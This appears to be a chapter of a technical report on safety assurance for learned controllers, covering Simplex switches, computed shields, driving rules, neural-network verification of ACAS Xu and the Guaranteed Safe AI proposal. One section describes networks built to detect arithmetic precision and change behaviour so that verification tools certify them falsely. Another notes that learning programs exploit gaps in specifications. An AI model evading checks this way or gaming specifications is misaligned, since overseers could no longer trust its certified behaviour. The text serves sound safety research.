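A plant cannot undo a bad valve movement the way a program can discard a bad list, so the simple controller must take over while it can still bring the plant back to a safe state. Suppose the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second and the simple controller needs 20 seconds to stop the rise. The pressure could climb another 2 bar, so for a limit of 12 bar the takeover must come at 10 bar or below. A learned controller that manages production, with a conventional trip that can override it, is already a small Simplex system.

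Foo summarises the conclusion of Sha's paper about reliability in slides of the same title. Splitting a development budget among several versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the versions are combined, and a simple, dependable core matters most. On that view, one pressure switch would do more for a plant's reliability than three trained networks that vote.

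### Computing which actions to block

A shield intervenes more selectively than a Simplex switch, because it overrules single actions and otherwise leaves the policy in charge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute one from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any behaviour the model permits:

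1. Start with every state that satisfies the specification.
2. Remove each state from which no action keeps every possible next state inside the set.
3. Repeat until a pass removes nothing.
4. In the states that remain, block every action that could lead outside the set.

For example, a tank has levels 0 to 5 and overflows at 5. At each time step, the controller chooses "run", which adds 0, 1 or 2 to the level, or "shut", which lowers it by 1 (an empty tank stays empty). The starting set is levels 0 to 4. "Shut" keeps the tank in this set from every level in it, so the second step of the method removes no levels and blocking can begin.

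| Level now | Possible levels after "run" | Level after "shut" | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | run, shut |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | run, shut |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | run, shut |
| 3 | 3, 4, overflow | 2 | shut |
| 4 | 4, overflow | 3 | shut |

The shield therefore allows "run" only at levels 0 to 2. At those levels, a learned policy can take any action, and the tank will not overflow even if the policy chooses "run" every time.

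The removal step matters when a state is not yet a failure but every action from it leads to one. Suppose the valve jams at level 4, so that "shut" fails there and the level rises to 5. The tank has not overflowed at level 4, but no action can prevent it from overflowing, so the first pass removes that level. Levels 0 to 3 remain after the second pass. The shield now has to keep the tank out of level 4, so it allows "run" only at levels 0 and 1.

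Alshiekh and colleagues describe a more realistic tank that holds 100 litres. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again. Since the level must stay below 100, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93. The complete model of this small problem has 602 states.

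The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could then lead to a violation whatever the controller does. Unnecessary interventions come from a model that permits too much, and engineers can reduce them by making the model more precise.

### Training with a shield in place

A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or let the policy choose and then replace any unsafe choice. The second method also works for a trained policy that engineers have frozen.

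When the shield replaces an action during training, the designers must decide what reward the rejected action gets. They can penalise it, which teaches the policy to avoid it, though Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. They can instead give it the reward that the replacement earned, but then the policy never has to learn to avoid danger. The shield has to stay on after training in either case.

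This avoids the problem in the key-and-hammer puzzle, where training could not reinforce a response that the model never tried. But it also makes the policy a poor backup for the shield. Suppose a policy misses one demand in ten and a separate shield misses one in a hundred. If the misses were independent, both would fail on one demand in a thousand. A policy trained behind a shield, however, may have learned no emergency response. It could then miss every demand the shield misses, and the combined rate would be one in a hundred.

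### The guarantee covers only the model

The proof is correct, but it covers only tanks whose level rises by at most 2 in a step. If the real inflow to the small tank can add 3, the guarantee fails at level 2, because the shield allows "run" and the level can then rise to 5, which overflows the tank.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the controller, since the safety guarantee covers only behaviour the model allows. Taken literally, this means that after one impossible jump, say from level 0 to level 3, every later action counts as safe and the shield stops blocking. An engineer would want the jump to trigger a shutdown instead, because it reveals the model's error while the tank still has room.

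Engineers can also include the larger inflow in the model from the start. The shield then allows "run" only at levels 0 and 1, which widens the safety margin but reduces production.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the same point about shields in general, that if the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. According to the review, the time to compute a shield grows in proportion to the model's size, and current methods handle billions of states. Nine plant readings, each divided into ten levels, make a billion combinations, and forty readings make 10⁴⁰. A shield for the vessel would therefore have to use a handful of variables that somebody had judged relevant.

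### Shields that accept a small risk

In some systems, no action is safe against everything that could happen. No manoeuvre guarantees that a drone will avoid another aircraft that flies erratically, and any sensor may fail. Designers of such systems use a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the system makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

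The shield applies the threshold to each decision separately. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 10 per cent over four steps, in which a risky action carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time. The shield allows the action at every step, because the policy could behave safely from then on. A policy that takes the risk all four times has a 34 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴). On the vessel, a policy that used up an allowance of 0.0005 every hour would have about a 99 per cent chance of causing a rupture within a year. The break-even chance for a single decision is therefore a bad threshold for a shield that decides thousands of times.

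These shields also need probabilities, which engineers may not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate them while the policy trains. The method starts with a list of which states can follow which. It counts how often each transition occurs, calculates a range for its probability and recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes. The standard version assumes the worst value in each range, so if an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, it blocks the action.

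They tested the shield on five small simulated tasks and repeated each run 100 times. In "gravity", a program collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The table shows how the results depend on how far ahead the shield looks.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
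|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 | 40.1% |
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% |

In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield, because the danger lay further off. A shield for the vessel would have to look far enough ahead to cover the time the slowest fault takes to become irreversible. In gravity, safety improved steadily as the shield looked further ahead, but the reward fell almost to zero.

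The shield did less well on a simplified aircraft task. Its threshold was 5 per cent, but 8.3 per cent of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, and having the shield look further ahead made no difference. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on whichever actions seemed least dangerous.

The method would not suit a working plant, because during training the program took a random action 5 per cent of the time without the shield checking it. Without these random actions, a cautious shield kept the program from learning that unfamiliar actions were safe. On the vessel, such a shield would have to block an unfamiliar state until the data had ruled out a serious risk, which takes about 6,000 visits. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method with a strict safety guarantee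 during both training and use, but only where engineers already know the dynamics that affect safety.

### Few applications so far

Most of the published evidence comes from similarly simple problems. In a demonstration described by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone tries to hit it. The shielded program never had a collision. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded program took, because it did not have to learn to avoid collisions. In other tasks, a shield may slow learning by keeping the program away from states it would have learned from. Researchers first applied shields for reinforcement learning to computer games and only recently to robots and driving.

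Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say that shielding has seen little use, even in reinforcement learning research. They blame the tools, which required a specialist modelling language and a lot of manual programming to connect a shield to a learning program. Their software library makes the connection in a few lines of Python and automatically produces models for a family of grid worlds. For anything else, somebody still has to write the model, which they expect to be the remaining obstacle. Better tools should make experiments more common, but engineers will still need to know how the physical system behaves, such as how fast a corroded valve closes.

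### A written rule set for driving

Safe driving can't be reduced to keeping a single quantity below a limit, because it depends on what other people do. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five principles mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

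For the first principle, the smallest safe gap between two cars in a lane is

v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind responds after t seconds, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is

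10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap between two cars shrinks below the minimum safe distance, the car behind must brake, whatever its learned planner proposes. Such a rule could have helped the driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, which often described the pedestrian in the road correctly but then planned a path through them. The rule would have needed a sensor that accurately measured the distance to the pedestrian.

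RSS assumes a less severe worst case than the tank calculation does. It assumes that other drivers stay within stated limits, because a car that prepared for everything they could physically do could never pass oncoming traffic. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though the car could still be in one that someone else causes. The safe gap depends on the assumed limits, just as the tank calculation depends on the assumed inflow. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 40.4 to 58.8 metres, and a car that keeps the shorter gap could hit the one in front.

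### Rules that leave something out

The specification for the 100-litre tank has four clauses: the tank must not run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each setting, open or closed, for three seconds. No clause requires the tank to supply enough hot water, so a controller rewarded for saving energy could keep it almost empty all day without breaking a rule.

A learning program is likely to find such gaps, as the Road Runner program did with its learned blocker. A computed shield has no such gaps within its model, but optimisation can still push the policy towards states where the model is wrong or which the specification doesn't cover.

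Supporters of written rules can reply that a rule about outcomes, such as the pressure limit, also covers causes that nobody has named, although engineers still need to model how fast the pressure can rise. Rules can also include deadlines, such as "the valve closes within two seconds of the alarm", because in this field a safety property is any requirement whose violation shows up within a finite time. That definition excludes goals with no deadline, such as "the drone eventually arrives". Könighofer and colleagues explain that these goals are harder to enforce because the shield cannot tell whether the policy would have met them later without help.

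People can read a safety specification, unlike a network, and notice what is missing. This is harder with the shield computed from the specification, which is typically a table with thousands of entries. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) convert the table into small decision trees. In their example, one tree shows that braking is the only action a vehicle is allowed because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, and another shows how keeping the speed would lead to a collision. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. An inspector could use them to find a wrong rule, but a hazard missing from the model will also be missing from the explanation.

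### Recognising when to take over

Every shield acts on an estimate of the current state. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's library must supply a function that translates the program's observations into states of the model, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes in that translation. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

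If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can allow for them. If the small tank's gauge may read one level too low, a reading of 2 could mean level 3, so the shield should allow "run" only at readings of 0 and 1. More generally, a shield can block any action that would be unsafe in some state consistent with the readings. But a camera that overlooks a pedestrian has no comparable limit on its error, because the pedestrian could be anywhere in the picture.

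The takeover may also be needed because conditions have left the operational domain. The National Academies committee describes two kinds of detector for this. One checks whether the system is still inside its domain, for example by using satellite positioning to confirm that a car is on a motorway and a camera to detect fog. The other, a novelty detector, flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. Either kind will make errors of its own if it relies on a learned component.

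Novelty detectors can miss faults because they compare a new input with the network's internal representation of familiar ones, and the committee points out that networks learn to represent only what their training task required. If the stirrer's torque hardly varied in the vessel's training data, the network may have learned to ignore it, and the detector could then miss the loss of the blades. A range check on the torque sensor would catch that fault, but it would miss an emergency in which each reading is normal and only the combination is unusual.

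Novel situations that the detector misses can account for most failures. If 2 per cent of demands fall outside the operational domain and the policy fails on all of them, a detector that catches nine in ten still leaves a PFD of at least 0.002. A more sensitive detector would catch more but also raise more false alarms.

Engineers can test a detector by withholding some known novelties from its training and counting how many it catches. The committee adds that the result is valid only if those novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. The committee expects the other kind of detector to be easier to evaluate, and suggests that independent teams collect the test data.

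The committee also recommends responses that fall short of a full takeover. When a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view and leaves more time to stop. A plant could similarly reduce its feed while an operator investigates. Because these responses are less disruptive than a shutdown, engineers can set them to trigger on weaker evidence of a problem. This helps with ambiguous inputs, but if the detector misses a problem entirely, it will not trigger a cautious response either.

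### When stopping is not safe

Simplex and shields both need a safe state or action to switch to. For the vessel, that is the tripped state, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a collision avoidance system cannot instruct a pilot to descend when the ground is too close. Braking to a halt on a level crossing puts a car in more danger. Even in a chemical plant, cutting power to a stirrer during a reaction that produces heat can cause the runaway reaction that operators were trying to prevent.

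The shield calculation can reveal this problem before anyone installs the system. Suppose the small tank's valve leaks, so that "shut" may still add 1. Neither action is safe at level 4, and the first pass removes that level. Level 3 could then rise to 4, so the second pass removes level 3. Further passes remove the rest, which means no shield exists for this tank. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement if possible, though an engineer might prefer to add a drain.

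In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) check in advance whether the shield can find a safe action in every state, a property called realizability. Their method handles continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, and they tested it on a robot navigation problem and a simulation with several moving agents. A positive result shows that the shield can always find a safe action in the system as modelled, but the physical system may still have states where no safe action exists.

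If the system can still reach a state with no acceptable action, the shield usually takes the least dangerous action available. Rieder and colleagues call such a state "dangerous". In a "critical" state, some actions are still safe enough, and in an "unsafe" state, the violation has already happened. If the risk threshold is 5 per cent and the only two actions carry risks of 30 and 40 per cent, the shield takes the first. The safety guarantee no longer holds in this state, and whether the shield picks the safer action depends on the accuracy of the two risk estimates.

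How well a fixed safety rule works therefore depends largely on whether developers control the system's surroundings. The vessel's engineers can install relief valves and backup cooling so that a trip leaves it safe, and they can test those parts every year. A car's developers do not control the road, and a fixed rule cannot supply the estimates needed to decide whether the car should brake or keep going on a narrow bridge with traffic close behind.

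## Mathematical proof that a trained network obeys its rules

A shield overrides a policy's dangerous actions while the plant is running. Engineers can also analyse the policy before they install it and try to prove that it never takes a dangerous action. If the policy is a neural network, they choose a region of inputs and look for a proof that covers every input in that region. For the vessel, they might prove that the policy trips at every pressure between 10 and 12 bar, whatever the other 39 readings are.

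Such a proof covers combinations of readings that have never occurred, so nobody has to wait for them or simulate them. It shows that the network obeys the rule everywhere inside the region, whereas 2,995 tests without a failure rule out only a PFD above 0.001. A proof could also justify the high starting confidence that shortens testing in conservative Bayesian inference.

### Bounds on a tiny network

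Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it computes max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, one ReLU h and one output y:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 1 − h

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the rule is that y must never be negative. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the range of x through each operation in turn:

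1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1.
2. h therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 1.

So y is never negative. These three steps prove this for every value of x in the range, including those that a million tests would miss.

Intervals can also be too wide to prove a true statement. For x between 0 and 1, max(0, x) − x always equals 0. Interval arithmetic puts each term between 0 and 1 without tracking that both come from the same x, so it puts their difference between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x into ten equal pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1, but no number of cuts narrows it to exactly 0.

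A better method keeps track of the formulas. Since x is never negative here, max(0, x) equals x, so max(0, x) − x is 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an exact method has to treat positive and negative values separately because the ReLU behaves differently on each side of zero. The expression equals 0 when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so its exact range is 0 to 1. Intervals alone give −1 to 2.

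Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases the proof has to check. Thirty such ReLUs could produce about a billion cases, and 300 could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers have limited memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The table gave them as many correct examples as they wanted, but they still didn't know whether the networks also gave sensible advice between those examples.

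Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

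*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of ReLU networks. It searches for an input that breaks a given rule, and proves the rule by showing that no such input exists. The search builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other ReLUs, and after splits on about a tenth of them, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the rest.

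The table shows the results for seven of the ten properties they tested. They proved the other three, which concerned one network each.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
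| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Both proved for all |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

Proving the first property for 41 networks took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

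The 35 violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. In that case the written property was wrong. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

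### Correct advice that ends in a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single output. A network can satisfy all of them and still let two aircraft collide, because its advice changes where the aircraft is a second later, and therefore the network's next input.

Suppose an aircraft has an intruder directly ahead, and its network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. Each output is a turn, as the rule requires, but the aircraft returns to its original heading every two seconds. Similarly, a proof that a policy trips at every pressure above 11 bar does not guarantee that the vessel stays below 12 bar, because the pressure can keep rising after the trip.

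Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed conditions that made the problem easy for the system: the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory at once. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same height.

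They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small pieces, by position, speed and heading.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones where the advice would have led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

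If the search gets back to that distance, it has found a path from a safe start to a collision. To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. They then replayed each path on the original system without rounding.

The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces and usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, so the turn came too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. A third collision followed a switch from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder's direction passed directly behind the aircraft, where the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

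Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds these failures. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters included about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest the protected aircraft flew in any collision was 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

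These failures do not show how often the system would fail in service, because random encounters across the whole operating range are not representative of real traffic and the networks were an early prototype. But a collision the system causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, and comparing only the number of collisions with and without the system can hide it.

The search also produced a proof that the version with rounded inputs is safe, under the same ideal assumptions, if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof does not cover the original networks, so an engineer relying on it would have to install the rounded version. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half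 a second. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

### Sizes and properties now within reach

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on a shared set of problems. The ten ACAS Xu properties gave 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, including those that Reluplex could not answer. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47.

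The table shows the best results on some of the other problems.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools had to prove | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controller never leaves a safe set of states | 12 of 12 (6 proved, 6 violated) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 123 of 200 (all proved) |
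| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 (all violated) |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 (all proved) |

(For the vision transformers, one tool claimed all 200 proofs. The table gives the next-best result, because the team that proposed these problems, which also competed, had removed most of those with known violations, so this set might not expose a false proof.)

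The safety certificates address the weakness that Bak and Tran exposed. A certificate is a network that marks some states of a system as safe. The tools must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule, and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. If both hold, the system can never leave the marked states. The proof covers the controller and the system's motion together, but these systems have only two to six variables.

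The VGG-16 result shows that large networks can sometimes be verified, although VGG-16 is small by current standards. The language model that failed to produce valid moves in the key-and-hammer puzzle is about 50 times larger. Proofs about image classifiers are also limited, each usually covering only images that differ slightly from a single recorded photograph. No such proof would cover a pedestrian in an unusual costume whom nobody has photographed. These proofs therefore still require examples of rare events, unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, which cover whole ranges of distance and speed.

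Networks trained to make proofs easier can also lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one that labels 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a tool could prove that the label stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

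Proving that a car always recognises a pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of which images contain one, and nobody knows how to write it. One workaround uses a second network to generate images from a few numbers. In another set of problems from the competition, the generator drew a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The tools had to prove that a network would estimate the distance correctly from the image. The best tools found 8 proofs and 12 violations in 21 problems. Such a proof covers every image the generator can draw in the chosen range, but the simulation gap remains, because a real camera may produce images that the generator cannot.

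If engineers can prove that a network obeys a rule, they can usually also enforce that rule with a switch or a shield. A proof needs no extra component at run time, however, and it can also cover false trips, for example by showing that the policy never trips while all forty readings are normal. But the main reason to use a learned policy is to detect patterns that nobody can write down as rules, and a proof cannot show that the policy detects those patterns.

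### Proofs undone by rounding

Most verification tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it cannot store 100,000,001. Consider the sum

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000.

A computer that adds from left to right loses the 1 and gets 0, while one that first cancels the two large numbers gets 1. A policy that trips when the result exceeds 0.5 therefore trips only on the second computer.

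Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate such proofs. They found inputs for which small changes altered a trained network's answer, even though a verification tool had ruled this out. They also constructed networks that made a second type of tool give wrong results.

A tool can allow for rounding in its own calculations and still give a misleading proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding its output on the computer where it runs. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every tool they tested was vulnerable.

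These networks were deliberate attacks, which matter most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. If the developers are honest, rounding is mainly a danger near a rule's limit. Engineers can then prove a slightly stricter rule, for example that y is at least 0.001 instead of 0, provided they know that the total rounding error cannot exceed the margin. They can also run the network on every rounded input, as Bak and Tran did, but the check must use the same arithmetic as the aircraft.

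The competition's organisers also have to allow for rounding. They treat a violation as certain only if the network, run on a reference computer, breaks the rule with no tolerance allowed. If the violation holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not overturn another tool's proof. In one set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, one tool proved 34 properties, and two others each reported violations of 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property must have been both proved and reported as violated. The organisers penalised none of these tools.

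Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid violation. The worst had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof.

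### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

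Bak and Tran's analysis has the same structure on a small scale. Their world model is the equations of motion, their specification is the minimum distance of 500 feet, and their verifier is the backward search.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as today's infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. They would require developers to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability. A regulator could then refuse a new system without first finding a fault in it.

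Critics argue that nobody can model physical and social systems well enough for such proofs to give much assurance. The ACAS Xu analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight, which real pilots do not always do. A model of the chemical reactor may leave out faults such as the loss of the stirrer's blades. A proof about an AI system that gives financial advice to millions of people would need to model how they respond and how their responses move the market. Social systems are harder to model than machines because people can change their behaviour once they know what the model predicts. Harm to society is also much harder to define mathematically than a distance of 500 feet.

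One reply is that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting what will happen, as the shield calculation does when it treats the environment as an opponent. The proof then holds for anything in that range. But if the range is wide enough, safety may be impossible to prove. Bak and Tran point out, for example, that no collision avoidance system can be safe against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft.

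Proponents can settle for a proof that the chance of harm is below some limit. This is closer to what engineers already require of a protective system, but the world model then needs probabilities for how intruders behave, which have to come from data. If the data contain few emergencies, the world model has the same problem with rare events as a trained network.

Engineers can also keep checking the model while the system runs, and switch to a simple controller if the model proves wrong. Like any Simplex system, this needs a safe state to return to, and it doesn't help if the first sign of an error is an accident.

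The strongest reply to the critics is that every decision to deploy a system rests on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets other people examine them. A test on simulated emergencies also depends on a model, which its users may never examine. This is a good reason to attempt a proof for machines in controlled surroundings. But the critics have the better argument so far about systems that act on society at large, because an explicit model helps little if nobody can tell whether it is roughly right.

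### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, was to provide the largest practical test of the proposal, with Dalrymple as programme director. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the original plan of early 2024 was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical work. The programme's Technical Area 1 builds the mathematical tools, and Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning that would use them. In June 2025, ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's tender listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

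Five months later, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead broaden the mathematical toolkit so that the next generation of general AI systems could use it. It said that it still believed in the programme's vision, but that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA has since cancelled Technical Area 2.

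The competition offers some support for this reasoning. Over two months, two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck, the tool that came second. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition. General-purpose AI can evidently help build verification tools, though this does not show that it can write an accurate model of a chemical plant.

According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has become programme director, and Dalrymple has moved to technical advisor. Cybersecurity is a comparatively easy test of the approach, because a program's code already describes precisely what the program should do, whereas engineers have to work out a reactor's behaviour from measurements. Success there would therefore leave the critics' main objection, about physical and social systems, largely untested.

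## Planning from an explicit model, tested in aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks to reproduce a table that developers had calculated from an explicit model. The developers wrote down how aircraft and pilots tend to behave, assigned penalties to collisions and alerts, and had a computer find the advice with the lowest total penalty for every situation in the model. This kind of planning needs an accurate model but no recorded emergencies. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace TCAS, an older system with hand-written rules. Researchers have compared ACAS X with TCAS in millions of simulated encounters, so collision avoidance is a good case for studying what planning gains and where it fails.

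### How a planner works out what to do

Planners usually describe a problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states a system can be in, the actions available, the penalty for each action, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Dynamic programming solves the problem by working backwards from the outcomes. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. Then J(s) is the smallest value, over all actions a, of

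c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′),

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state.

Suppose the vessel's pressure during a production batch can be normal, high or very high. At very high pressure, running on ruptures the vessel with probability 0.001 and otherwise brings the batch to a safe end. The calculation starts there:

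1. At very high pressure, running on costs 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 on average, and a trip costs 500. The planner trips, so J is 500.
2. From high pressure, one batch in five goes on to very high pressure and the rest end safely. Running on costs 0.2 × 500 = 100, which is less than a trip. The planner runs on, and J is 100.
3. From normal pressure, one batch in 100,000 reaches high pressure. Running on costs 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001, so the planner runs on.

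The vessel reaches very high pressure in only one batch out of 500,000, but the computer evaluates that state the same way it evaluates the normal one. If the state were a thousand times rarer, its entry in the table would still be "trip". A program that learned by operating the vessel could learn about the state only when it occurred. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes dynamic programming as off-line reinforcement learning for a completely known system. On that view, planning and training differ mainly in where the probabilities come from.

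If the true chance of rupture at very high pressure is 0.0001, continuing to run has an expected cost of only 100 units, so every trip there wastes 400 units on average. If the model uses 0.0001 but the true chance is 0.001, the planner continues to run, at an expected cost of 1,000 units, when a trip would cost 500. Repeating the calculation cannot reveal either mistake, because it takes the probability as given.

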